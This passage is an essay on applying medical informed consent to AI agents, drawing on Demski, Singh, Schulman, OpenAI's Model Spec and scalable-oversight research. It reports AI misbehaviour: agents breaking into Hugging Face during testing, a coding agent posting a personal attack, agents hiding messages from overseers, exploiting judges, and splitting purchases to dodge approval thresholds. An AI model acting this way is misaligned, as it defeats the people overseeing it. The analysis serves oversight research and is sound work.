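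The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the survey version by comparing it to convicting a defendant on statistics alone. Even if 80 percent of women like the patient would refuse a ventilator, she may be one of the other 20 percent, and the figure includes no evidence specific to her. The personalized version partly answers this objection but requires far more private information.

The water system could already act as a personalized predictor, since it holds two years of the manager's decisions. Such predictors may soon be common. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. They expect that asking users to consent to every step would fail because it would teach people to click without thinking, as cookie banners did. One alternative they mention is an agent that learns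 what its user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. They don't say how large a departure should trigger the question.

Accuracy is a misleading basis for setting that threshold. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be right far more often than relatives are when they predict patients' choices, but it would miss every refusal. If the utility tests the system's predictions, it should count how many of the manager's refusals the system predicted, especially refusals of changes that her staff could not undo.

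### Why "you would have agreed" is weaker than "you agreed"

Even a perfect prediction that someone would consent does not amount to their permission. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all." In his example, a man does not know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle anyone to force him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

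A person who is asked can also set conditions or raise questions. The manager might have agreed to the pumping schedule only if the alarms stayed as they were, or asked a question that changed the plan. A forecast that she would say yes leaves out both possibilities. If the schedule went ahead on that forecast and harmed someone, she could fairly say that she had never taken responsibility for it.

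Predictions also become harder to check once the system stops asking for consent. While it asks, refusals reveal its mistakes. After a year of acting on predicted consent, the newest entries in its record would mostly be its own guesses. Jenkins and colleagues note that the same authorization may carry different weight today than it did yesterday, and a system that no longer asks will be slow to detect such a change.

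Medicine also does not let a surgeon who wants to operate act as the patient's surrogate. An AI system that acts on predicted consent has both roles, because it proposes the change and decides that the approver would have accepted it.

A surrogate can still use a prediction when a patient is unconscious, since nobody can get a real answer from her, but a manager who is busy or asleep can be asked at another time. For decisions too fast for her to make, she can authorize a specific response in advance, such as closing the river intake, so the system doesn't have to predict what she would want. For routine decisions, predicted consent seems tolerable if the change is small and easy to reverse, closely resembles changes she has read about and approved, and is reported to her the same day. Missouri's reason for demanding better evidence in Cruzan's case applies to anything irreversible. Jenkins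 and colleagues suggest that software could block certain actions until the user proves her identity and consents, while leaving the agent flexible elsewhere.

Predicting the manager's decision doesn't help when a plan is too complex for her to approve. The system might try to predict what she would say if she understood everything it understands, but no such person exists. Her answer might also depend on the order in which she learned the facts, so the system could choose an order that led her to approve.

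### People who were never asked

Unlike a patient, the water manager would mostly be accepting risks for other people, in the town and in the village that buys its water. Jenkins and colleagues raise the same problem about agents in general, since an agent can affect bystanders who never dealt with it, and it is unclear whose consent should cover those effects.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that asking everyone affected for consent does not work, and that earlier attempts to extend informed consent to engineering projects, land use planning and business had failed. One difficulty is that planners can't say precisely who is affected. A water utility, for example, has a list of its customers, but not of the commuters who drink from the tap at work or the children not yet born.

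Hansson also pointed out that informed consent gives each person a veto, which is unrealistic for a project that affects many people. If the town has 20,000 adults and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing the new chemistry, the chance that at least one refuses is about 86 percent. Someone could also object to the by-products of the old treatment. If every resident could veto any treatment, the town might have no permissible way to treat its water.

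His main objection was that asking for consent emphasizes accepting or rejecting a finished proposal. People who will live with a decision should be able to take part earlier, when planners are still working out the alternatives. If the residents saw the water system's proposal only when it was ready for a vote, they could not suggest replacing the eastern mains first.

He allowed that consent may still suit a company's dealings with particular people, such as customers and employees. For example, some disinfectants that are safe to drink are dangerous in dialysis, because the water passes close to the patient's blood. If the new compound might be one of these, the utility should contact each home dialysis patient and make sure their treatment is safe before changing the supply. The utility can't make individual arrangements like this for the rest of the town.

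Collective decisions have a different justification from medical consent. Plato compared politics to medicine and wanted experts to rule in both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A common defense of democracy against Plato's view uses the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority is more reliable than its members if each is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently. If 101 such voters each have a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. This defense does not support consent in medicine, where a single patient can refuse what many physicians advise.

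The theorem gives only weak support to a town vote on the AI's plan. Residents who all read the same two-page summary would not judge the plan independently. If the summary misled them, so that each had a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 16 percent of the time. A better reason to hold a vote is that it would show what the residents want.

### Research on people who cannot consent

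American regulators have accepted consultation with a community in place of individual consent in one narrow area. Since 1996, an FDA rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed researchers to test treatments on emergency patients without their consent. A review board can approve such a trial only if:

- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, treatment has to start before anyone can consent for them, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance;
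- the treatment may benefit the patients themselves, and its risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment;
- the researchers could not practicably run the trial otherwise.

The researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place, though the communities cannot veto it. They must publish the trial's plans and risks before it starts, publish the results, and appoint an independent committee to monitor the data. During the trial they must try to reach someone who can legally consent for the patient or, failing that, ask a family member whether he or she objects. They must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may then leave it.

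The PolyHeme trial, which began in 2003, showed how little consultation can achieve. American ambulance crews gave an experimental blood substitute to badly bleeding patients. People could opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet, but only those who had heard of the trial would know to ask for one. Critics also complained that patients kept receiving the substitute for up to twelve hours in the hospital, where real blood was available, so the rule's condition that existing treatments be unsatisfactory no longer held. About 13 percent of patients given PolyHeme died within a month, compared with about 10 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

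The utility could not meet the FDA's conditions, because the existing water is not life-threatening and the residents can decide for themselves. But it could adopt the duties to consult, publish and monitor. It should start consulting before the system settles on a plan, since Hansson's objection applies as much to a public meeting held after that point as to a consent form.

### Technology as an experiment on society

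The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment that needs ethical scrutiny similar to that of a medical one. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) illustrates the idea with the iPhone, whose long-term effects were as uncertain as those of a new cancer drug, though nobody demanded a decade of trials. A description of van de Poel's project by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticizes both supporters and opponents of new technologies for assuming that society makes a single decision to accept or reject them. Some of a technology's effects will always be unknown until people use it, so van de Poel asks under what conditions it is acceptable to find out that way.

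He derives his conditions from the principles of medical research ethics. They include the following:

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn the risks. The organizers contain and monitor them, expand gradually, and can stop. |
| Doing good | Society can reasonably expect to benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for what. |
| Respecting people | Those exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body approves it. |
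| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out or get extra protection. Hazards and benefits fall fairly, and the organizers can reverse harm or compensate for it. |

Here, approval by a democratic body replaces the individual veto, which avoids Hansson's problem. The water board is elected, so it can probably approve a pilot for the town. It can't approve one for the neighboring village, whose people have no vote in its elections, so the village's own council should decide whether to keep buying the water.

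Withdrawal is harder because people can't easily stop using tap water. The utility could offer free bottled water in the pilot district, though people would still wash in the new supply. The pumping schedule also raises a problem of justice, since the whole town would share the savings while only people on the eastern mains would bear the risk of low pressure. The board could spend the first savings on replacing those pipes.

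### Whether anyone can consent to superintelligence

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no one can obtain consent for the most capable AI. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he argued that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be an experiment on eight billion people without their consent. Even if they wanted to consent, he added, "they cannot give informed consent. They don't understand those things."

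His argument depends partly on the claim that some decisions of a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains could never be explained, even in principle, which he defends in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He accepts that simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully explainable, and that other systems fall in between. He also holds that a superintelligence would be unpredictable and uncontrollable. In a 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said that testers can check whether a flight-booking program lets someone depart after the date she needs to arrive, but nobody knows what to check in a system that invents new physics.

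An AI's decisions being unexplainable would not by itself prevent consent, just as patients can consent to an antibiotic without knowing how it works. Unpredictability is a stronger reason to doubt that consent is possible, because people who can't know even roughly what will happen seem to have nothing definite to agree to.

Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, offers the best reply to this. He accepts that an AI able to change how it operates can leave users unable to know what they are agreeing to, a problem he calls radical ignorance. But people seem able to consent in other situations where they are radically ignorant. He explains that the surrounding institutions can protect a person's autonomy well enough for her consent to be valid even if she isn't perfectly informed. For example, the volunteer in a first-in-human trial can accept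 unknown dangers because a committee has limited them, monitors are watching, and someone can stop the trial. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025) discusses Daniel Villiger's related argument that patients can consent to treatments that may change them in ways they can't foresee.

This reply works only if the institutions can still stop the AI. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the protections that make it acceptable to consent without understanding would be missing. So the disagreement is much more about whether anyone can control the AI than about whether ordinary people could follow an explanation.

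Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, answered that AI improves in steps, so people can learn from each system before building the next. Yampolskiy replied that developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and that small accidents work like vaccines, since people survive them and carry on. Each man could cite as support an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The break-in was a limited warning of the kind Fridman expected, and Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that at least two laboratories had since paused some of their most advanced work for a couple of weeks. But the agents did their damage during testing, before any decision to release them, and Yampolskiy fears that a much more capable system would escape at that stage.

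Hansson's objection also applies to Yampolskiy's argument. Eight billion people would not all agree to a superintelligence even if they all understood it, just as they would not all agree to a new power grid or the car. If every technology needed unanimous consent, nearly all of them would be forbidden. Yampolskiy's comparison with cars suggests a better version of the argument. People can weigh road deaths against the benefits of driving because they have figures for both, and he thinks they would have no such figures for superintelligence.

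He wants a permanent ban, with narrow systems used for jobs such as predicting how proteins fold. Others would accept a collective form of consent. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tens of thousands of people signed a statement that year calling for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably.

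It is unclear how much buy-in would be enough. A narrow majority can reasonably choose a town's water treatment, partly because the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. They would lose that chance if a superintelligence were built that nobody could switch off, so scientists would have to broadly agree that this would not happen before a majority could fairly decide for everyone else.

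## Proposals for AI that acts only on informed consent

Yampolskiy treats the impossibility of consent as a reason not to build superintelligence. Other researchers have asked whether developers could build an AI that needs consent before it acts. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, sketched one in a 2019 post, "Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?" The AI would act only when confident that a person wants it to do something and understands the consequences.

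Demski wanted an alternative to value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and then pursues it as effectively as it can. He begins by imagining a golem that suffers constantly but says it wants to go on living. People who care most about suffering might kill it, while those who care most about preferences would let it live. Demski's friend Andrew Forrester would also let it live, but his reason was that the decision was none of his business.

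Demski then imagines a golem that would really prefer to die but can't admit this to itself, and would need a long time to realize it. A helper guided by the golem's true preferences might kill it, but one who respects its autonomy would leave it alone. This second helper might talk with the golem about what it wants, but would not set out to convince it that it wants to die.

In the comments, Demski described a person as consenting to something like a probability distribution over the plans the AI might carry out, though he called this description very rough. On this view, the person can consent without knowing exactly what the AI will do, much as a patient agrees to an operation without knowing where each stitch will go.

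### The household robot

Demski's example is a robot that sits still in its owner's house until it has her consent to act. It watches her to infer what she consents to, and assumes she accepts being watched because the packaging carried prominent warnings. If it concludes that she doesn't understand that it is watching, it may shut itself off.

The robot takes no orders until it is confident that she has read the instruction booklet. The booklet recommends that she first tell the robot she consents to discussing what her commands mean. The robot may then ask clarifying questions and explain consequences she seems to have missed. If she skips this step, the robot will often fail to act and won't explain why.

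A user can also invite the AI to discuss how they could work together. The AI then asks about her likes, dislikes and difficulties, and suggests ways to help. It avoids prying questions, even though they might teach it the most, because she would not expect them from that invitation. It must also be careful about what it infers, since she may not want it to know some things.

Demski does not require explicit consent for everything. A robot that knows its user takes cream in her coffee should simply add it. Otherwise, she would have to approve each movement of its arm. A glance can convey consent in the right context, and someone who says yes under duress has not consented. He accepts that explicit consent makes misunderstandings much less likely, which is one reason people often insist on it when the stakes are high.

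Inferring consent works well for adding cream to coffee, because a mistake spoils only one cup. It works less well for watching people, since a guest who never saw the product's packaging hasn't agreed to be watched.

### Bananas and hurricanes

Nobody understands all the consequences of any action. If a robot goes out to buy bananas, it disturbs the air slightly, and over time this changes which cities hurricanes destroy. Demski thinks the robot's owner can still give informed consent to the errand. But if the robot walked in just the right way to set off hurricanes that caused an economic collapse, the owner would have to consent to that separately.

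Both cases involve destroyed cities, so they differ in what people can foresee, not in the size of the change. On an ordinary errand, as far as anyone can tell, the robot is as likely to spare a city as to destroy one, so the owner has no reason to go without bananas. A foreseeable collapse would give her a very good reason to do so. "The consequences" therefore has to mean the ones that would matter to her decision, which is roughly how courts define a material risk.

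Without this limit the robot would hardly ever act. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that she understands each of twenty consequences, and its mistakes about them are independent. The chance that she understands all twenty is about 36 percent. If only three of them matter, the chance that she understands those is about 86 percent.

The limit also depends on how much the robot can foresee. If it could predict that leaving at nine rather than ten would send a storm into a city, the time of the errand would become material.

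### Is consent easier to learn than values?

Demski doubted that his proposal avoids the main difficulties of value learning. The robot has to work out the owner's beliefs to tell whether she is informed, and her preferences to tell whether she consents. People are also irrational. If she buys cigarettes every day but says she wants to quit, the robot can't tell what she wants without some theory of the mistakes she makes.

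One commenter mentioned websites that treat continued browsing as agreement to cookies, and user agreements that nobody reads. They thought that building a robot that could distinguish kinds of consent would be as hard as solving AI safety itself. Another thought that informed consent is less complicated than human values, so an AI might learn it reasonably well and would then probably behave well, though not as well as possible.

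The hopeful view seems right for ordinary requests. The robot can ask the owner whether she wants this one thing and knows what it involves, so it doesn't need to know everything she values. If she wants coffee in bed, it can check that she doesn't want the coffee poured into the bed. Asking helps less when a plan is as complicated as the new water chemistry, or when the AI's wording determines the answer, as in Kumar's problem.

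Demski's best argument is that requiring consent stops an AI from taking badly worded requests too literally. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and loses all her files. Under Demski's rule, the assistant could not delete them, because she doesn't know that it plans to. The assistant can recognize that she is unaware of the plan without knowing how much the files matter to her. But it needs some idea of her values to decide which surprises to mention, since she probably doesn't care what it names a new folder.

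A commenter objected that people value autonomy, so an AI that had learned their values perfectly would respect it anyway. Demski replied that the consent rule is for cases where value learning goes wrong. For example, an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of what people want might change their preferences to suit its plans. It would usually have to deceive them to do this, and deceived people have not given informed consent.

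The hopeful commenter also compared the proposal with corrigibility, which here means that an AI is trying to help people. A somewhat corrigible AI would want to become more corrigible, because the people it helps would prefer that. An AI that only follows a consent rule has no such reason to improve it. If its developers wrongly let a distracted "yes" count as consent, it could keep accepting distracted answers indefinitely. Another commenter suggested that a small mistake in a rule may do less damage than a small mistake in a goal. Both commenters may be right, in which case the errors would be small but permanent.

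Demski's rule is hard to apply to people who can't consent. A robot that fully respected a baby's autonomy could not change the baby's diaper. Demski suggests that other principles may apply when someone can't give informed consent. But he asks what this would mean for adults, who may be unable to understand some consequences of an AI's actions. If the AI pursued their preferences in those cases, it would again rely on value learning for the decisions that people are least able to check.

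### Consent from everyone affected

Demski thought the robot might need consent only from people its action affects, but an action that affects the whole future would then seem to need everyone's consent. He did not know how to approach this. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, writes that ideally anyone whom an action harms or might harm must consent to it. In his example, a user called Alice has agreed to let her agent post a picture of her with her friends, but the agent should also make sure that the friends consent.

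Taken literally, this would give everyone affected the kind of veto that Hansson thought unrealistic, and a company could not fire anyone who wanted to stay. Singh acknowledges that the rules of a particular group or institution can limit which kinds of consent its members may give, but someone also has to decide whose consent an action needs. In surgery that is usually the patient, but there is no equally simple answer for a photograph of five people or a town's water supply.

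Singh blames many of the problems with consent in computing on "notice and choice", a doctrine that Alan Westin introduced in 1967. Under it, a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what information it collects and asks them to agree. But users can rarely work out how companies will combine and share the information, and they can't negotiate the terms. Singh also cites the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. On this view, the government treats people who never consented exactly like those who did, so it makes no difference whether anyone consented. Demski's robot could have the same problem if it acts as though everyone in the house has read the packaging.

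Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent:

- Others can observe the consent.
- Nobody coerced the person.
- Her beliefs are true and complete.
- She is mentally fit to decide.
- She means to consent.
- She is paying attention.
- She meets legal conditions, such as a minimum age.
- The party asking does not have her under its power.
- That party has not misled her.

The third criterion would invalidate nearly all medical consent, because nobody has complete beliefs about an operation. Elsewhere Singh asks only that the consenting person's beliefs include the relevant facts, which is more reasonable. Attention is a useful addition to the usual five elements, because someone who is able to understand a request may still approve it without reading it. The criterion about power may be the hardest for a very capable AI to satisfy.

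Singh requires that others can observe consent, and Demski does not. Singh describes a dispute over whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. If it is a state of mind, it is unclear how it gives anyone permission before the person expresses it, and if it is communication, it is unclear what to do about someone who says yes by mistake. Demski's definition mentions only what the person wants and understands, so a robot that correctly guessed that its owner wanted her kitchen repainted might start painting. Demski probably would not want this, because he thinks respect for autonomy rules out deciding for people without their prior permission.

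Singh proposes research but has not built a system. He wants agents' requests for consent to be explicit "yet not tedious", even when consent depends on fine distinctions. Approval prompts for programming agents are explicit but tedious, while Demski's robot avoids tedium by inferring consent.

### When to ask

Developers already have rules about when an agent should check with its user. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, control side effects and stay within bounds. The models should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also says it expects agents to fill in details themselves when instructions are incomplete.

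This resembles the discretion a surgeon has during an authorized operation, but clarifying questions serve a different purpose from informed consent. The assistant asks them to find out what the user means, whereas a doctor explains an operation so that the patient knows what the doctor plans to do. An assistant could understand a request perfectly while the user had no idea what carrying it out would involve. The Model Spec partly addresses this by telling models to give users the information they need to make their own informed decisions.

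However, companies that build products on OpenAI's models can give the model instructions that outrank the user's. The document acknowledges that users may not see these instructions and that the company's goals may differ from the user's. A patient would want to know if her surgeon was also taking instructions from someone else. OpenAI does ban the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and it publishes its general rules partly so that people can see them.

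John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed something much closer to medical consent in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023). He expected AI to outperform people at basically every job, which would create strong economic pressure to let it run companies and perhaps governments. He suggested building AI systems that ask a human for approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or a decision that significantly affects someone, like firing an employee. Before approving, the person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might have to teach her the background and quiz her.

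Schulman thought developers could start immediately, since an assistant that asked before spending money or sharing a password would also protect people from phishing. He expected a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it would slow things down. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* describes growing tired of approving a programming agent's commands and giving it blanket permission for many common ones. Those commands were small steps, however, and Schulman wanted approval only for important ones. If a company's AI made 200 consequential decisions a day and each took fifteen minutes to teach and test, that would take 50 hours a day, which seven employees could manage, though the delay might bother the company more than the wages.

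Schulman's most serious worry was that regulators would use the requirement to protect jobs and stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. He compared this with New York's subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

A more basic problem is that the AI would enforce the limit on itself. It would decide what counts as consequential, teach the approver and test what she had learned. The water system could classify the alarm reset as a technical detail and never ask the manager about it. Clear thresholds can fail too. An agent that needs approval for purchases over $10,000 could make twelve purchases of $9,000 without asking.

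*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, proposes that software outside the model check whether the user authorized an action each time an agent tries to use a tool, such as a database or an email account. This also helps when an attacker hides instructions in an email the agent reads, because the email's author has no authority over the agent. OpenAI's rules similarly give no authority to text that arrives through a tool, but OpenAI relies on the model to follow them and admits that its models do not yet fully do so. Some agents in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark overstepped, which is a good reason to have an outside check as well.

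### What each proposal includes

The proposals differ a good deal in how they treat the five elements of informed consent:

| Element | Demski | Singh | OpenAI | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The robot explains consequences its owner seems to have missed, once she allows it to | The person has the relevant facts and nobody misleads her | Models give users what they need to decide, but some instructions stay hidden | The AI explains its reasons, the costs and the benefits |
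| Understanding | Required | Required, along with attention | Clarifying questions check the model's understanding of the user | Required, with teaching and perhaps a quiz |
| Capacity | An open question | Required | Rules can vary with a user's age | Not discussed |
| Voluntariness | Agreement under duress does not count | Required, and the party asking must not have power over her | Manipulation is banned | Not discussed |
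| Authorization | The robot may infer it | Others must be able to observe it | Instructions, some of which outrank others | Explicit approval of each consequential action |

Schulman does not discuss capacity or voluntariness, and this omission matters because he imagined AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. An approver could pass the quiz but still be too tired to decide well, or could agree because the AI argued better than she could.

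Medicine also limits what a patient may consent to. OpenAI sets similar limits, such as not letting any user authorize its models to help build biological weapons. Demski and Schulman set no such limits, so an AI could carry out a terrible plan if its owner fully understood and wanted it. Demski's requirement that other affected people consent would stop many such plans, if he could find a workable version of it.

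A patient can also complain or sue after an operation. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's important actions to whoever authorized them, confirm that the agent stayed within what that person delegated, and contest the result. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three. The manager would need records that allow this to show that she approved a pumping schedule but not the alarm reset.

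## Where the doctor-patient comparison fails for superhuman AI

Patients who understand little of what they sign usually come to no harm from it, because they have other protections. Other surgeons can tell when their surgeon is wrong. The surgeon bases his risk estimates on earlier operations, can lose his license, asks patients for only a few decisions, and is a human being with a body and fears much like theirs. A town that relies on approval to govern an AI system far more capable than its staff must replace each of these protections or do without it.

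### Whether anyone can check the adviser

A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, who trained elsewhere and could probably perform the operation himself. Before they could practice, both surgeons had to pass exams written by people who knew the answers. If something goes wrong, an expert witness can tell a jury what a careful surgeon would have done. These checks don't require the patient to know any medicine, but they do require people about as able as the surgeon they are checking.

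No human could do the water system's work, so its second opinion would have to come from another AI system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports the idea that a weaker AI can judge a stronger one if a critic also examines the answer. But in 85 to 100 percent of the reviews that wrongly endorsed an answer, the critics had accepted the first system's framing of the problem and checked the answer against that. On programming problems, in 35 to 70 percent of their wrong approvals, the judges had run only the test cases that the other systems supplied. A surgeon who gave a second opinion after reading only the first surgeon's letter would make the same mistake. The utility should therefore give a second system the sensor data and the town's goals, and show it the first system's plan only after it has made its own.

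The second system also can't be a copy of the first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that many copies of one model can fail in the same way, and *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) observes that a model can't detect errors it makes consistently. Surgeons from the same medical school also share some blind spots, so the difference between the two cases is one of degree, and using models from different developers would reduce it.

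A wide capability gap is harder to fix. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when the stronger AI leads by 400 Elo points, enough for a chess player to win about ten games in eleven, oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and 9.4 to 13.5 percent of the time in three other games. The games were artificial, so I would not apply these rates to a water plant. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a similar finding from an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues, that weak judges can oversee strong models until the gap becomes too large. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) also write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

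### Checking what one could not have devised

The manager may be able to check a plan she could never have thought of. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, even if solving it took an hour.

According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a good check must accept only true answers, take far less work than producing an answer, and hold up when a system is trained to get false answers past it. These checks exist today only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, runnable programs, and games with fixed rules. Human raters and AI judges eventually fail the third requirement.

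In a simulation, an honest but imperfect judge picked the best-looking of 4,096 answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the answers' real quality, and it achieved about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. That judge's errors were random, but when developers train a system against a fixed judge, the system learns to exploit the judge's errors, so the scores keep rising while the real quality peaks and then falls.

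Many of the water system's claims are hard to check. The manager's staff can easily calculate whether the night pumping will fill the tanks, but judging whether the system has modeled the compound's long-term effects correctly is much harder. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that a person who judges whether someone else chose the right model needs about as much skill as the one who chose it. The judge often needs more, since spotting a convincing mistake is more difficult than not making it.

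### The informed oversight problem

Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains the informed oversight problem, a related difficulty described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An overseer scores an agent's actions, and training pushes the agent toward whatever earns high scores. The agent does best by doing what the overseer wants if her scores take account of everything it knows about an action, but a bad action can earn a high score if the agent knows something she doesn't.

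An overseer who is smarter than the agent may still be unable to evaluate its work, because the agent may have thought of something that she didn't. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku that has many solutions but hands in only part of the grid, and the overseer wants to know whether this part belongs to a complete solution. She can solve the puzzle herself, but her solution will probably be different, so it won't tell her whether the agent's part can be completed. Similarly, if she wants cat pictures without secret messages hidden in them, she can't tell which pictures have one.

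A comment on the Arbital page points out that the Sudoku agent could settle the matter by showing its full solution. This doesn't work for the pictures, because there is no short proof that a picture contains no message, though an agent can prove that one does by revealing it. The claim that nothing in the new water plan will hurt the town is more like the claim that a picture contains no message. The system can show the savings, but it can't prove in two pages that there is no hidden danger.

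An overseer may therefore need to be so much more capable than the system she oversees that she knows everything relevant that it knows. Medicine comes fairly close to this, since another surgeon who reads the notes and scans can learn most of what the first surgeon knew. With a superhuman AI, the overseer is less capable than the system. She could ask to see its reasoning, but she would also have to understand it. Christiano hoped to give her AI assistants, so that together they would know more than the system they were checking. The assistants would then need overseeing too, so this works only if each system in the chain is close enough in ability to the one that checks it.

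In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an inscrutable argument about physics. People could approve the design and see what happens, or they could refuse anything they don't understand, which would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things" the AI could do.

### A record of past cases

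A patient doesn't need to know why an operation sometimes fails if surgeons have kept a record of how often it does.

AI systems could build such records far faster than surgeons can. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year needs fifteen years to reach 3,000. If a thousand utilities used the water system and each approved ten pumping changes a day, the system would reach 3,000 on the first day. If none of those 3,000 went wrong, the manager could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such changes go wrong. So for routine actions, she could have better evidence than most patients get.

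The count covers only changes of the same kind, so she couldn't use it to judge a new disinfectant. A large number of changes also doesn't make slow harms such as corrosion appear sooner, though the damage would be easier to notice across more towns. And developers replace their models often, so most of a new version's record may come from its predecessor.

New operations have no track record either, so this is also a difference of degree at first. But a more capable adviser will more often propose things nobody has done, which is much of the reason for having one. Eventually, most of its important proposals might be new, and any risk figures in the summary would then be only the system's own estimates.

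### Someone to answer for the harm

A careless surgeon may be sued, lose his medical license, and stop getting referrals from colleagues. The person making the decision faces these risks himself and knows about them when he decides.

The nearest substitute is holding the developer and the user responsible. According to Yao, a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a defense in itself. Yao thinks courts can use an agent's log to find where it departed from what the user authorized. Such a log could be better evidence than anything in *Canterbury* or *Schloendorff*, where the two sides remembered the conversations differently. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. A court would ask whether the agent checked its limits, disclosed its uncertainty, confirmed its course with the user and kept usable logs. A judge could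 apply most of this standard without knowing whether the agent's plan was wise.

Deciding who pays would still be hard. Negligence law usually holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and neither the developer nor the user can foresee which mistake an agent will make. Some scholars answer that such failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this establishes some duty of care, but says it does not settle how to divide the blame.

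Unlike a doctor, an AI agent has no career to lose. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and not reviewed the post. The incident can embarrass the operator, and the developer can retrain the model. Nobody knows whether the prospect of retraining influences a model the way the prospect of disgrace influences a surgeon, so for now the law has to focus on the companies.

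Fines and damages deter a company less when nobody is likely to discover what it did. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by skipping a safety test, and victims would trace the harm to it only one time in fifty. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the shortcut unprofitable on average. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies similar reasoning to training AI, with larger penalties where detection is less likely. The scheme assumes that some piece of advice exists that would let the overseer detect what the AI conceals.

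As the capability gap grows, courts may also become unable to judge whether an AI's advice was careful. An expert witness would have to explain what a careful adviser would have done differently, and there might be no human who could. The penalty needed to deter careless advice would then exceed anything a company could pay. Liability would still work for harms that are obvious to everyone, such as a burst water main.

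### Thousands of decisions a day

A surgeon asks for consent once and then makes hundreds of small decisions, and an anesthetist adjusts drugs from minute to minute without asking anyone. Doctors can work at this speed because one consent covers many acts, and a person overseeing an AI agent can likewise approve a plan or a standing rule. The agent's speed is therefore a difference of degree, but a very large one. An agent that takes ten steps a minute takes 4,800 in an eight-hour day, and a person who spent twenty seconds reading each step would need nearly 27 hours.

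Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code rose in the leading open-source AI projects they analyzed, while human review comments per line fell. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Adding reviewers might not be enough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people achieve, because organizations may forgo oversight to save money or through negligence.

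Bodkin and colleagues would deal with the volume by sampling. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without AI assistance. Together, the team would need to thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but not why a trained model acts as it does. If they couldn't explain the work, its development would stop until they could. After repeated failures, the team would lose its permission to release anything.

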